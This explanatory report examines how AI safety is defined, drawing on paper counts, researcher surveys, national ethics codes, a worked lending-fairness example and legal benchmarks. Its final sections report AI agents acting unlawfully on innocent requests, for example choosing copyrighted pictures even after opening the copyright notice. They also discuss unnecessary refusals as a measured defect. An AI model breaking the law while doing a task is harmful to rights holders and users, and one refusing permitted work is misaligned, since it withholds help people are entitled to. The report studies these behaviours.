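A collection that included law journals might give a different result. All ten conferences are computing conferences, including the three devoted to ethics and society, and legal scholars publish much of their work elsewhere. One of the few outlets that Juric and colleagues could name for AI policy was *Computer Law and Security Review*, a journal that a count of conference papers would leave out. The 211 papers make up 0.3% of everything in the ten conferences, so research on governance is rare there, but the count doesn't measure how much exists overall.

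A subject can be important to AI safety even if few papers cover it. *Whose Safety?* also found 28 safety papers on four other subjects combined: controlling models that might resist oversight, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Hardly anyone would exclude these subjects from the field. Companies and government institutes often publish such work in their own reports, which the study did not collect. Policy research may be missing from the study's count for the same reason.

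### Research by AI companies

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted policy research as safety research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five large AI companies or six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. One of their eight categories was for papers that treat AI safety as a challenge "requiring legal and policy frameworks" as well as technical solutions. An earlier count by Delaney and colleagues covered only technical research on models before their release, which excluded policy.

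Even with this wider definition, the companies consistently gave policy and governance low priority in their research. Their work on alignment and testing grew quickly, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched by keyword. After dividing credit for jointly written papers, they found about nine company papers that mentioned finance, compared with 36 from universities. On auditing, testing standards and similar forms of disclosure, they found seven from companies and 15 from universities.

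They blame commercial incentives. A company has the best data on how its products behave after release, but publishing evidence of harm could expose it to lawsuits or put off customers. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to a study of biased lending as much as to a study of regulation. But the counts alone don't show whether the cause is commercial incentives or something else, such as what the companies' researchers know how to do.

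The method could also have missed some policy work. The first stage searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "risk" and "accountability", but not "law", "regulation" or "liability". Each paper could belong to only one category, so a proposal for tests that regulators could use might have been classified as testing. Company policy staff also write briefings and responses to government consultations, many of which never become research papers. The finding therefore covers only published research, and a company that publishes almost none on regulation could still be spending heavily to influence it.

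### What surveys told their respondents

The largest surveys of researchers defined AI safety before asking about it, so they don't directly show what researchers think it includes. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people in autumn 2019 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of those contacted, 17% took part. The survey described AI safety research as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Its three examples were all technical, including making algorithms easier for people to interpret.

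After seeing that definition, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. A similar survey in 2016 used a different definition with four examples, one of which was policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Zhang and colleagues changed the definition after consulting machine learning researchers who worked on AI safety. This is some evidence that people in the field thought of AI safety as technical in 2019, though they may have wanted the change for reasons unrelated to policy.

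In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues listed 13 challenges for companies and governments to manage, including making sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. So although they defined safety research as technical, they treated safety itself as partly a job for governments. ETO and Bengio hold the same two views.

A 2023 survey in the same series as the 2016 one kept the older definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an experiment within that survey. Some respondents saw the original four examples of safety research, while others also saw a fifth, work to identify and reduce bias in AI models. Both groups then said how much priority society should give AI safety research. Their answers did not differ significantly, and 70% of the 1,329 respondents wanted it to have more priority.

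| Survey | Was policy research an example of AI safety? | Was work on bias an example? | Respondents who wanted higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | No | 47% |
| 2019 | No | No | 68% |
| 2023 | Yes | For some respondents | 70% |

A general change in opinion is a more likely explanation for the rise in support between 2016 and 2019 than the removal of policy from the definition, because support was about as high in 2023, when policy was among the examples. The experiment suggests that including bias does not put researchers off, which should reassure people who fear that a broader definition would lose the support of engineers. Researchers were not asked whether bias belongs in AI safety, and because all of them saw the policy example, the experiment can't show whether including policy affects support.

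That example also refers to research on maximising the benefits of AI, which would not count as AI safety under the harm-reduction definition and fits poorly with the survey's general description, which was about minimising risks. A respondent who rejected the example might still have accepted a study of how to stop discriminatory lending.

*Expert Survey* (2025) came closer to the ranking that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. Specialists rated only technical areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability, which were defined in terms meant to capture how much severe harm researchers could prevent with $10 million of funding. A 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI had similarly used expert opinion to identify promising policy measures. Because the surveys covered technical research and policy separately, a funder still could not tell whether experts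 would put $10 million into interpretability or into working out how to license AI models.

### Governance researchers in the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as a culture, looking at what its members believe and how they work. According to the summary in *Whose Safety?*, they describe it as an epistemic community, a group of experts with shared beliefs about a problem and how to study it. The community includes governance researchers and people who work on alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Its members share a commitment to reducing long-term and catastrophic risks, and their funding sources overlap.

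This boundary is nearly the reverse of ETO's, which favours technical work on bias over policy research. The community Ahmed and colleagues describe would readily include a lawyer drafting a treaty on the most powerful models but might not include an engineer correcting bias in a lending model. They are also describing a social group, whose members may work together because they share worries and funders, and may have no view on how to define the field.

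In 2026, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI* and interviewed 17 of them. They admitted anyone who considered their own work relevant, including governance practitioners who may not publish and would be missing from a count of papers. Thirty-two respondents named technical research as their main area, 26 sociotechnical research, 25 governance and 10 normative work such as philosophy. These figures don't measure the makeup of the whole field, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference intended to bring different disciplines together and sought out people from underrepresented areas.

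Technical researchers favoured working across disciplines least, even in this group, which one would expect to favour it. The difference was statistically significant against both the sociotechnical and the governance researchers. However, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. One governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

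The survey was mainly about research with people, such as interviews, field studies and user experiments. All the groups wanted to do more of it than they did, but technical researchers saw less advantage in it over other methods than sociotechnical researchers did. One policy manager told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". For example, an audit can measure bias in a lending model, but a legislator considering requiring human review also needs to know whether loan officers would notice the bias and correct it.

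These studies are slow and expensive. Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had fully planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Publication counts give both kinds of paper the same weight, so they tend to overstate computational research's share of the field's effort.

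## What ethics codes in different countries say about safety

Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have published hundreds of ethics codes for AI since about 2016. Most include safety or something close to it. An engineer who wants to follow them needs to know whether "safety" means the same thing in EU, Chinese and Indian codes, and whether any code defines it precisely enough to build a system that meets the definition.

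### How researchers compare codes

Researchers usually collect a set of documents, mark each passage with the principle it expresses, and count how many documents contain each principle. Marking passages takes judgement. If a bank's code promised that its lending model would not disadvantage any community, one researcher might mark the promise as fairness and another as preventing harm, so their totals would differ.

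*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) counted how many of 84 documents included each ethical principle. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

Jobin and colleagues counted safety under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, together with security, precaution and bodily integrity. The figure of 60 is therefore for the whole category, not for safety alone. The harms the codes specified were mostly discrimination, loss of privacy and physical injury. To prevent harm, the codes recommended technical measures and governance, including audits and compliance with the law.

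Both sides of the dispute over the scope of harms can use these results. Most codes treat fairness and privacy as principles separate from safety, which supports a narrow definition of safety. But many also describe discrimination as a harm, so it could count as a safety issue under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which depends on harm.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17, and safety and cybersecurity, counted as one issue, appeared in 15. It found no notes on technical implementation in 19 of the guidelines. The exceptions were the EU's guidelines, which had very few, and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. The published version of the study covered 22 guidelines and found such notes in only one, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

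These two studies describe the first wave of codes, and later comparisons are much larger. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) collected 200 documents in five languages from 37 countries. Each team member read a share of them, and one person then reviewed all the work to keep the standards consistent. The team sorted the principles into 17 groups. It also reported the results of an earlier comparison of 36 documents by Fjeld and colleagues.

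| Comparison | Documents | Category that includes safety | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Non-maleficence, with security, harm and prevention | 71% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | Safety and cybersecurity | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Safety and security | 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness | 78% |

The categories differ, even though their shares are similar. A company that promised only to earn its customers' trust could count towards the last row. Summaries of the research also label the 78% category inconsistently. The Week's *Challenges in implementing 'normative' AI guidelines, say researchers* (2023) reported the figure as the share of documents that mention "security", while *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a later analysis of 200 guidelines with the same figures, calls the category "reliability".

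The largest comparison of ethics codes appears to be *Mapping AI Ethics* by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), which covers 436 documents. They started with 730 from earlier studies and lists, then removed any that would not open, were not final versions in English, did not discuss AI ethics or made no recommendations. They used software to find which words tend to occur together, rather than marking passages by hand.

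Words related to "fair" appeared in 72% of the documents. The documents about fairness used much the same mix of technical, legal and business language as the whole collection, so the word seems to have spread to every group that writes such codes. Gornet and colleagues warn that the groups may not mean the same thing by it. Documents about explainable AI, by contrast, used highly technical vocabulary and almost no legal terms.

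Larger collections exist, but they don't compare ethics codes. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) describes a database of 734 AI initiatives from 78 countries and regional bodies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers a project with MIT that sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by criteria including the risks they address.

### What the counts leave out

The United States and Britain produced 40% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country had one of its own. Corrêa and colleagues collected more than twice as many documents, but still found only seven from Latin America and one from Africa, compared with 58 from the United States and 11 from China. Part of the gap comes from how researchers search. Corrêa and colleagues could not read Chinese or Arabic sources, and they point out that a search for AI guidelines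 would miss the privacy and data protection laws that 17 of the African Union's 55 members already had.

National AI strategies give a wider view, although they are plans for a country's AI industry and public services rather than ethics codes. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries for strategies and analysed 74 that were available in English. Of these, 68 included ethical use of AI as a principle, but only 23 made human rights a goal. Human dignity and diversity each appeared in fewer than 35. African countries' strategies closely followed the African Union's, while EU members gave less attention to diversity and inclusion than the European Commission did.

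Faveri and Bhasin recorded only whether each element was present, so one sentence on ethics counted as much as a chapter. Their count shows that governments feel obliged to mention ethics, but not how much they care about it.

Codes also pay little attention to the harms that worry Yudkowsky. Of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, 2% were mainly about long-term dangers, 47% were mainly about current ones, and the rest dealt with both. Gornet and colleagues found mentions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, in about 7% of their documents, and those documents contained hardly any technical language about it. Hagendorff was wrong to write that none of the 21 guidelines discussed existential threats, since at least one of them, the Asilomar principles, calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks.

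### Five public codes

The texts of five public codes agree more about safety than the categories suggest, though there are some real differences. This comparison uses the texts because word counts cannot settle what the writers meant by safety.

The European Commission's expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", under which systems should "reliably behave as intended while minimising unintentional and unexpected harm". Amodei and colleagues had described accidents in similar terms three years earlier. Privacy, fairness and human oversight are separate requirements.

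According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*, 193 states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Recommendation describes safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack. The harms it covers include damage to the environment and ecosystems, so its definition of safety is wider than the IEC's.

A committee of experts under China's science ministry issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021. Under the norms, developers should make systems more resilient and more resistant to interference, which European engineers would also call robustness. The norms put unusual weight on human control by stating that people should be free to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with it and suspend the system at any time.

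The Japanese government's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI had a principle of security but none of safety. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in 2024 to put those principles into practice, list both. Their safety principle covers harm to life, body, mind, property and the environment. It therefore includes psychological harm, as Fearnley and colleagues proposed for AI safety in general.

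India's government published principles for responsible AI in 2021. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) lists "safety & reliability" among them and puts privacy together with security. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 instead group safety with resilience and sustainability, and call for systems that can withstand shocks to society as a whole. The government adapted these later principles from a central bank committee's report on AI in finance, so lending was among the uses the committee had in mind.

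| Code | What safety mainly covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Reliable behaviour and little unexpected harm | None of their own, but the EU's AI Act makes related duties binding for some systems |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Unwanted harm to people, the environment and ecosystems | None; it advises member states |
| Chinese norms, 2021 | Resilience, resistance to interference and human control | No penalties, but separate rules require ethics reviews |
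| Japanese guidelines, 2024 | Harm to life, body, mind, property and the environment | Voluntary |
| Indian guidelines, 2025 | Secure, robust systems that can withstand wider shocks | Voluntary, alongside existing laws |

The codes are similar partly because people read each other's. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a 2022 study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 works that referred to ethical guidelines. Forty cited the EU's 2019 guidelines, 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and 21 cited the Chinese government's own governance principles. Governments also sign up to shared texts, such as the OECD's AI principles, which include robustness and have 47 adhering governments, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

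Many countries still have no ethics code to compare. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* reports that 14 of the 50 states in its figures had issued ethical guidance that covered AI in health. In 13 of those states, the guidance addressed well-being, safety and the public interest.

### From principles to technical goals

Developers have to turn each principle into something they can build and test. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, attempted this for the eight themes that Fjeld and colleagues found. They linked each theme to four kinds of technology, which deal with fairness, explanation, auditing, and safety and security. Some themes matched easily, but professional responsibility did not strongly match any of the four because it concerns how people behave.

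Toreini and colleagues linked human control mainly to explanation. That seems incomplete, because a loan officer who understands why a model denied an application still needs a way to reverse the decision. The table below therefore links human control to the ability to intervene.

| Principle | Technical goal | Example in lending | What codes usually leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Robustness | Irrelevant changes to an application do not change the decision | Which changes to test, and how many failures to accept |
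| Transparency | Interpretability | Engineers can trace a denial to its causes | Who should get an explanation, and how complete it must be |
| Human oversight | Ability to intervene | A loan officer can reverse a denial before the bank sends it | Who must check, when, and with what information |
| Fairness | Similar error rates across groups | The model wrongly denies the same share of each group | Which groups and errors to compare, and how large a gap to accept |

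Robustness is only part of safety, because a model that denied every applicant from one neighbourhood would be consistent but very harmful. The codes also do not set a maximum failure rate, unlike nuclear regulators. Without one, two companies can test the same model and disagree about whether it is safe.

Transparency is even harder to define, because people want different things disclosed. Jobin and colleagues found requests for companies to disclose source code, how they use data, the limits of their systems, who is responsible for them and how much they invest in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly asked for audits, while companies were more likely to propose technical solutions. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could help an auditor, but someone refused a mortgage would probably prefer a short, accurate reason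 for the decision.

The codes also differ in how much human control they call for. The EU's expert group wrote that human intervention in every decision "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable", and described looser forms of oversight, such as monitoring a system while it runs. India's medical research council wants a person to have ultimate control over clinical decisions, according to *AI ethics in Indian healthcare*. A hospital that sampled one diagnosis in a hundred for human review might meet the EU group's standard but would clearly fail the Indian council's.

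Some codes have become more specific. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. An engineer can test the shutdown part by trying to stop a system during a task, although the text doesn't specify how quickly it must stop.

Guidance outside the codes has grown too. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* describes a shift after 2020 from principles to detailed guidelines for companies. Tidjon and Khomh counted 121 tools and measures for putting principles into practice, including 28 pieces of software, 20 laws and regulations and six checklists, but concluded that effective tools and practical training were still lacking. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (March 2026) similarly criticizes ethics frameworks for rarely explaining how to select data, align a model or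 monitor it after release.

### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A more detailed code is not always easier to follow. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In group A, 800 would repay and the rest would default. In group B, only 500 would repay, perhaps because its members have less secure jobs.

One definition of fairness requires equal error rates, so that in each group the model wrongly denies the same share of people who would repay and wrongly approves the same share of people who would default. Another requires approval to be equally reliable, so that the same share of approved borrowers default in each group.

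Now suppose that the model denies 10% of the people who would repay and approves 20% of those who would default, in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 720 of 800 | 450 of 500 |
| Approved and would default | 40 of 200 | 100 of 500 |
| Total approved | 760 | 550 |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5.3% | 18.2% |

The model meets the first definition but not the second. To lower group B's default share to 5.3% while still approving 450 people who would repay, the bank could approve only 25 of the 500 who would default. That is 5% of them, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

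The same thing happens with other numbers. Let r be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of people who would default whom it approves. Among approved borrowers, the ratio of people who default to people who repay is:

(1 − r) / r × f / t

If the error rates are equal, both groups have the same f and t. If r differs between the groups, the ratio must differ too, unless f is zero, meaning the model never approves anyone who would default. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017.

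The conflict has already arisen in American courts, where judges used software called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by journalists that found that, among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as White ones. The company behind COMPAS, using a different but also reasonable definition of fairness, replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

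Fairness can also be defined as equal approval rates. The model in the example above fails that test, because the bank approves 76% of group A and 55% of group B. In their mortgage experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used another test, whether a decision changed when only the neighbourhood did. If a code calls only for "fairness", the bank is left to choose among these definitions.

### Do codes change what engineers do?

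Hagendorff asked whether ethics guidelines affect decisions in AI and answered, "No, most often not." The main experimental evidence was a 2018 study by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios to decide, on matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Only some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Seeing the code made no significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

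Hagendorff took this to mean that codes have almost no effect. The experiment supports only the conclusion that showing people a code once did not noticeably change their answers to hypothetical questions. With 168 participants split between two conditions, it could easily have missed a small effect. It also did not test what happens when an employer enforces a code, and Hagendorff lists weak enforcement among the causes of unethical behaviour.

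Ignorance of the principles may not be the main problem. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) cites a survey of 100 AI practitioners in which most were familiar with AI ethics but had trouble applying it. The paper itself looks for ethical principles in the standing instructions that developers write for AI coding agents. These instructions could put a principle into practice more directly than a code that an engineer read years ago, if developers include the principle and the agent follows it.

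Evidence about governments is also mixed. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework. The figure was 45% in the Global South. Of the frameworks there, 78% were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. This could mean that binding rules are more likely to lead to action, but richer countries also have more money and staff to carry out any policy.

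### Ethics as a required procedure in China

China has gone further than most countries in turning ethical principles into a procedure that researchers must follow. Ten government bodies issued trial measures for the ethics review of science and technology, and these took effect on 1 December 2023. The measures apply to AI as well as to fields such as medicine and the life sciences.

An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including experts in science and in ethics or law. Some members must come from outside the organisation. Researchers apply to the committee before they start. For work with data and algorithms, the committee considers whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and it must monitor approved projects. Researchers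 who avoid the review or submit false information can face penalties.

Some projects need a second review by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk, human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour or emotions, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. In August 2025, China's industry ministry consulted on a version of the rules written specifically for AI.

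This procedure avoids the weakness that McNamara and colleagues found, because it requires one person to fill in a form and another to read it, rather than relying on an engineer to remember a principle at the right moment. It may not make the systems safer, though. Organisations appoint their own committees and may choose members who rarely object, and a committee told to check for fairness still has to decide which kind of fairness it wants.

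The review also gives ethics codes a stronger claim to be part of AI safety. A code that nobody applies is at most a statement of aims, but a committee that delays a risky system until its developers add a way to shut it down has prevented harm by non-technical means. The same committee could delay a system because it might help citizens organise against the government. China's AI Safety Governance Framework raises the same problem for a wide definition of safety.

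### Wording and values

Some of the disagreement among codes is only about wording. European experts group safety with robustness, UNESCO's member states pair it with security, and Japan's ministries list safety and security separately. Engineers from all these places could still agree on a test that changes irrelevant details in 10,000 loan applications and counts how many decisions change. If a technical standard specified how to run the test, the heading it came under would matter little.

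Other disagreements remain after everyone has defined their terms. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from Fjeld and colleagues' comparison, in which a Chinese white paper and an Indian discussion paper, both from 2018, accept privacy as a principle. The Chinese paper allowed for AI to gather more information about people than they had agreed to share, while the Indian paper called for the public to understand data collection well enough to give real consent. Engineers can reduce what a dataset reveals about any one person, for instance by adding random noise to the results, but they can't determine whether a government needs that person's permission to collect the data.

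Values can also conflict within a single code. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while privacy principles give people more control over the use of their data. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) argues that technical fixes alone cannot resolve such trade-offs, including those between fairness and efficiency.

However, technical work can make some of them smaller. If the lending model in the example approved only 2% of the people who would default, instead of 20%, about 0.6% of approved borrowers in group A would default and 2.2% in group B. The gap would shrink from almost 13 percentage points to less than two, while error rates would remain equal across the groups. Few lenders can predict default that accurately, so someone still has to choose between the two definitions. If no code or law specifies one, the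 bank has to choose.

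## AI models tested against laws and designed to follow them

Laws usually specify what people may not do more precisely than ethics codes do, and researchers have begun to turn laws into tests for AI models. Some researchers also want developers to design systems that obey the law as a conscientious employee would. This work is technical because it concerns models rather than the companies that sell them, but it also requires reading statutes.

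### From policy documents to 314 risks

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is an attempt to list every risk that governments and AI companies had written into their rules. It draws on eight government documents and 16 company policies. The government documents are two EU laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI; and five Chinese rules on subjects such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. The policies come from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and set out what customers may not do with the companies' models.

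The researchers read every line without help from language models and noted each specific risk. If two documents described the same risk in different words, the researchers gave it one name. For example, OpenAI's policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed, and Google's policy for its Gemma models barred the unlicensed practice of those professions. The researchers treated these as shared risks but listed accounting separately because only Google had mentioned it. They then grouped the 314 specific risks into 45 mid-level categories, those into 16 broader categories, and those into four general headings.

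The total of 314 risks is less exact than it sounds. The researchers produced 60 discrimination risks by pairing types of discriminatory activity with 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and pregnancy, and 72 privacy risks by pairing types of privacy violation with types of data. These pairings account for 132 of the 314 risks, or 42%. A longer list of characteristics would have raised the total even if no government or company had changed its rules. The 45 mid-level categories are a better basis for comparing governments.

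| Government | Documents | Mid-level categories covered | A concern that the other two governments' documents lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 23 | Exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation |
| United States | 1 | 16 or 20 | Worse jobs and undue surveillance of workers |
| China | 5 | 23 | Disrupting social order |

The American figure is uncertain because the paper gives 16 in its text and 20 in a caption. It is also inconsistent about how many categories all three governments share. It gives the number as seven but then names ten:

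- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other crimes

Ten is the more credible figure because the paper identifies each one. That is a little over a fifth of the 45 categories. The unfair loan falls under at least two of them, automated decision-making and discrimination.

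President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. It was the only American document in the collection, so the three-way overlap existed in 2024 but no longer does. No company policy in the collection covered the order's concerns about workers, so none of the remaining documents cover them.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits American lenders from discriminating, but the collection left it out, along with most other general law, because the researchers were looking for rules about AI. This omission weakens one of their main conclusions, that companies prohibit more risks than governments regulate. For example, the count includes a company's ban on using its model for fraud but omits the criminal law against fraud.

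The researchers' stronger point is that only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. The count of 23 also included recitals, which explain a law's aims without imposing duties. A reader who searched the AI Act for the word "discrimination" could easily mistake a recital for a rule. But the figure of seven leaves out the GDPR, which also imposes binding duties, so it understates how much EU law covers.

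Company policies seem to follow local law to some extent. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered more than 90% of the categories in China's rules on generative AI and were the only ones to mention disrupting social order. Both omitted unsafe autonomous operation and advice in regulated industries, and instead told users to bear the risks of using the service.

### What a refusal score measures

AIR-Bench, also from 2024, turned these categories into a test. Earlier safety tests had covered between 26% and 71% of the 45 mid-level categories. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each specific risk, that ask a model for something a policy prohibits. A second language model grades each reply, using instructions written for that category. A refusal or safe answer gets full marks, an ambiguous answer gets partial marks, and a harmful one gets none. In the first results, refusal rates across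 22 models ranged from 15% to 89%.

Those models are now well out of date, and recent scores are hard to find. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page has answers from 66 models and marks the test as saturated, which usually means that it no longer separates the best models. The *AIR-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks scores, lists only Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, at 88%, about the same as the best result in 2024. Recent scores may be scarce partly because companies rarely publish such results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, while reporting on responsible AI tests "remains sparse".

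A score of 88%, even a current one, would not mean that a model obeys the law 88% of the time. Many of the prompts test compliance with company policies, and the EU and Chinese documents each covered only about half of the mid-level categories. The law also rarely requires a chatbot to refuse a question, so a model that refuses to write an insult may be following its developer's wishes rather than any statute.

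A model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score but be useless, so other tests check for unnecessary refusals. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. For instance, a question about how lenders used to exclude Black neighbourhoods is an ordinary history question, but its wording might trigger a refusal. Developers have started to train against both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, the company treated both as defects in the same training process, weighted by how severe the harm could be. If other developers do the same, a model with a slightly lower refusal score could be the better one.

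Refusal scores are also a poor measure of harm that nobody asks for. AIR-Bench could include a request for a lending policy that excludes an ethnic group, and any good model would refuse it. But in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, three of the four models discriminated without being asked to. A bank could therefore choose a model with an excellent refusal score and still break fair-lending law.

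Political speech raises a different problem, because countries disagree about what a model should refuse. The Chinese rules and company policies include risks such as "subverting state power", "damaging state interests" and "undermining national unity". AIR 2024 describes Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid some of these risks as censorship, and warns that covering more categories is not necessarily better. The taxonomy still includes these risks, so a test built from it gives models higher scores for refusing requests that fall under them.

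Suppose someone asks a model for a leaflet arguing that part of the country should become independent. Refusing would help the developer comply with the rules in China, but most people in Scotland, where independence is an ordinary election issue, would call it censorship. A single score has to be based on one of these countries' standards.

The effect on a model's overall ranking is small. With about 18 prompts for each risk, a model that refused everything under one political heading would score only about 0.3 percentage points more than one that refused nothing there. But the average hides the results that would matter to someone writing about politics. Separate scores for each country would be more informative, and GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* provides them for Singapore. Its June 2026 results cover 68 models and include whether they refuse prompts that are harmful in the local context.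 The scores are easier to interpret because the test specifies whose standards it applies, but they give little guidance to a developer in Brazil.

### Agents that break the law without being asked

Newer tests evaluate agents, which are models that can take actions such as opening files or sending emails. An agent can break a law while carrying out an innocent request, and researchers can check its actions directly against the law.

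Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, tested agents in six areas of EU law, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. They wrote 60 harmless requests that an agent could fulfil either legally or illegally, then used a language model to expand them to 600. They checked each agent's actions against a list of illegal choices, each with a citation to EU law. The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3% of runs and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1%. The paper's text gives the gap as 27.4 percentage points, but its results give 17.2. The margins of error for these two models overlap slightly, so their order is uncertain.

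Lichkovski and colleagues put the relevant legal passages into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply, which made almost no difference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make agents lawful by giving them the text of the law, but the result covers only one model. The researchers also discarded any run in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category. They had no human comparison either, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes an office worker would have made.

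*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) did include people. Agents had to choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or a pitch to investors. Of the 200 available pictures, half were public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service and half were copyrighted pictures from a stock photo company. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and quality, so the only reliable way to tell them apart was to open a file that contained the copyright notice. A suitable legal picture was always available.

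When the request did not mention copyright, the 11 models chose a copyrighted picture in about 38% to 50% of runs. The worst models did no better than an agent picking at random, which would have chosen one about half the time. Untrained people chose copyrighted pictures in about 36% of cases. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations in detail. In about 45, the agent had never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it had opened the notice but chose the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the user had already bought the rights.

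A reminder to respect copyright cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro chose copyrighted pictures for websites from 39.6% to 10.0%, and Llama-4-Scout's rate from 49.6% to 24.2%. People improved even more. With the reminder, none of them chose a copyrighted picture on two of the tasks, and 6.6% did on the third. That 6.6% was probably one person, because the 176 participants were spread across 12 combinations of task and instruction.

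Telling the models not to worry about licences had opposite effects on open-weight and closed models. All four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, chose copyrighted pictures more often than when nobody mentioned copyright, as people did. All seven closed models chose them less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences, even to dismiss them, may have prompted the closed models to check. The result matters to regulators because a company can't rely on a model's good behaviour under one instruction to predict what it will do under another.

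The reminder in *Copyright-Bench* may have worked better than the legal text in *EU-Agent-Bench* because the task was easier. Once reminded of copyright, an agent only had to read a label. Data protection and discrimination law often require judgement about purpose, necessity or effect. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show that the easier task was the reason.

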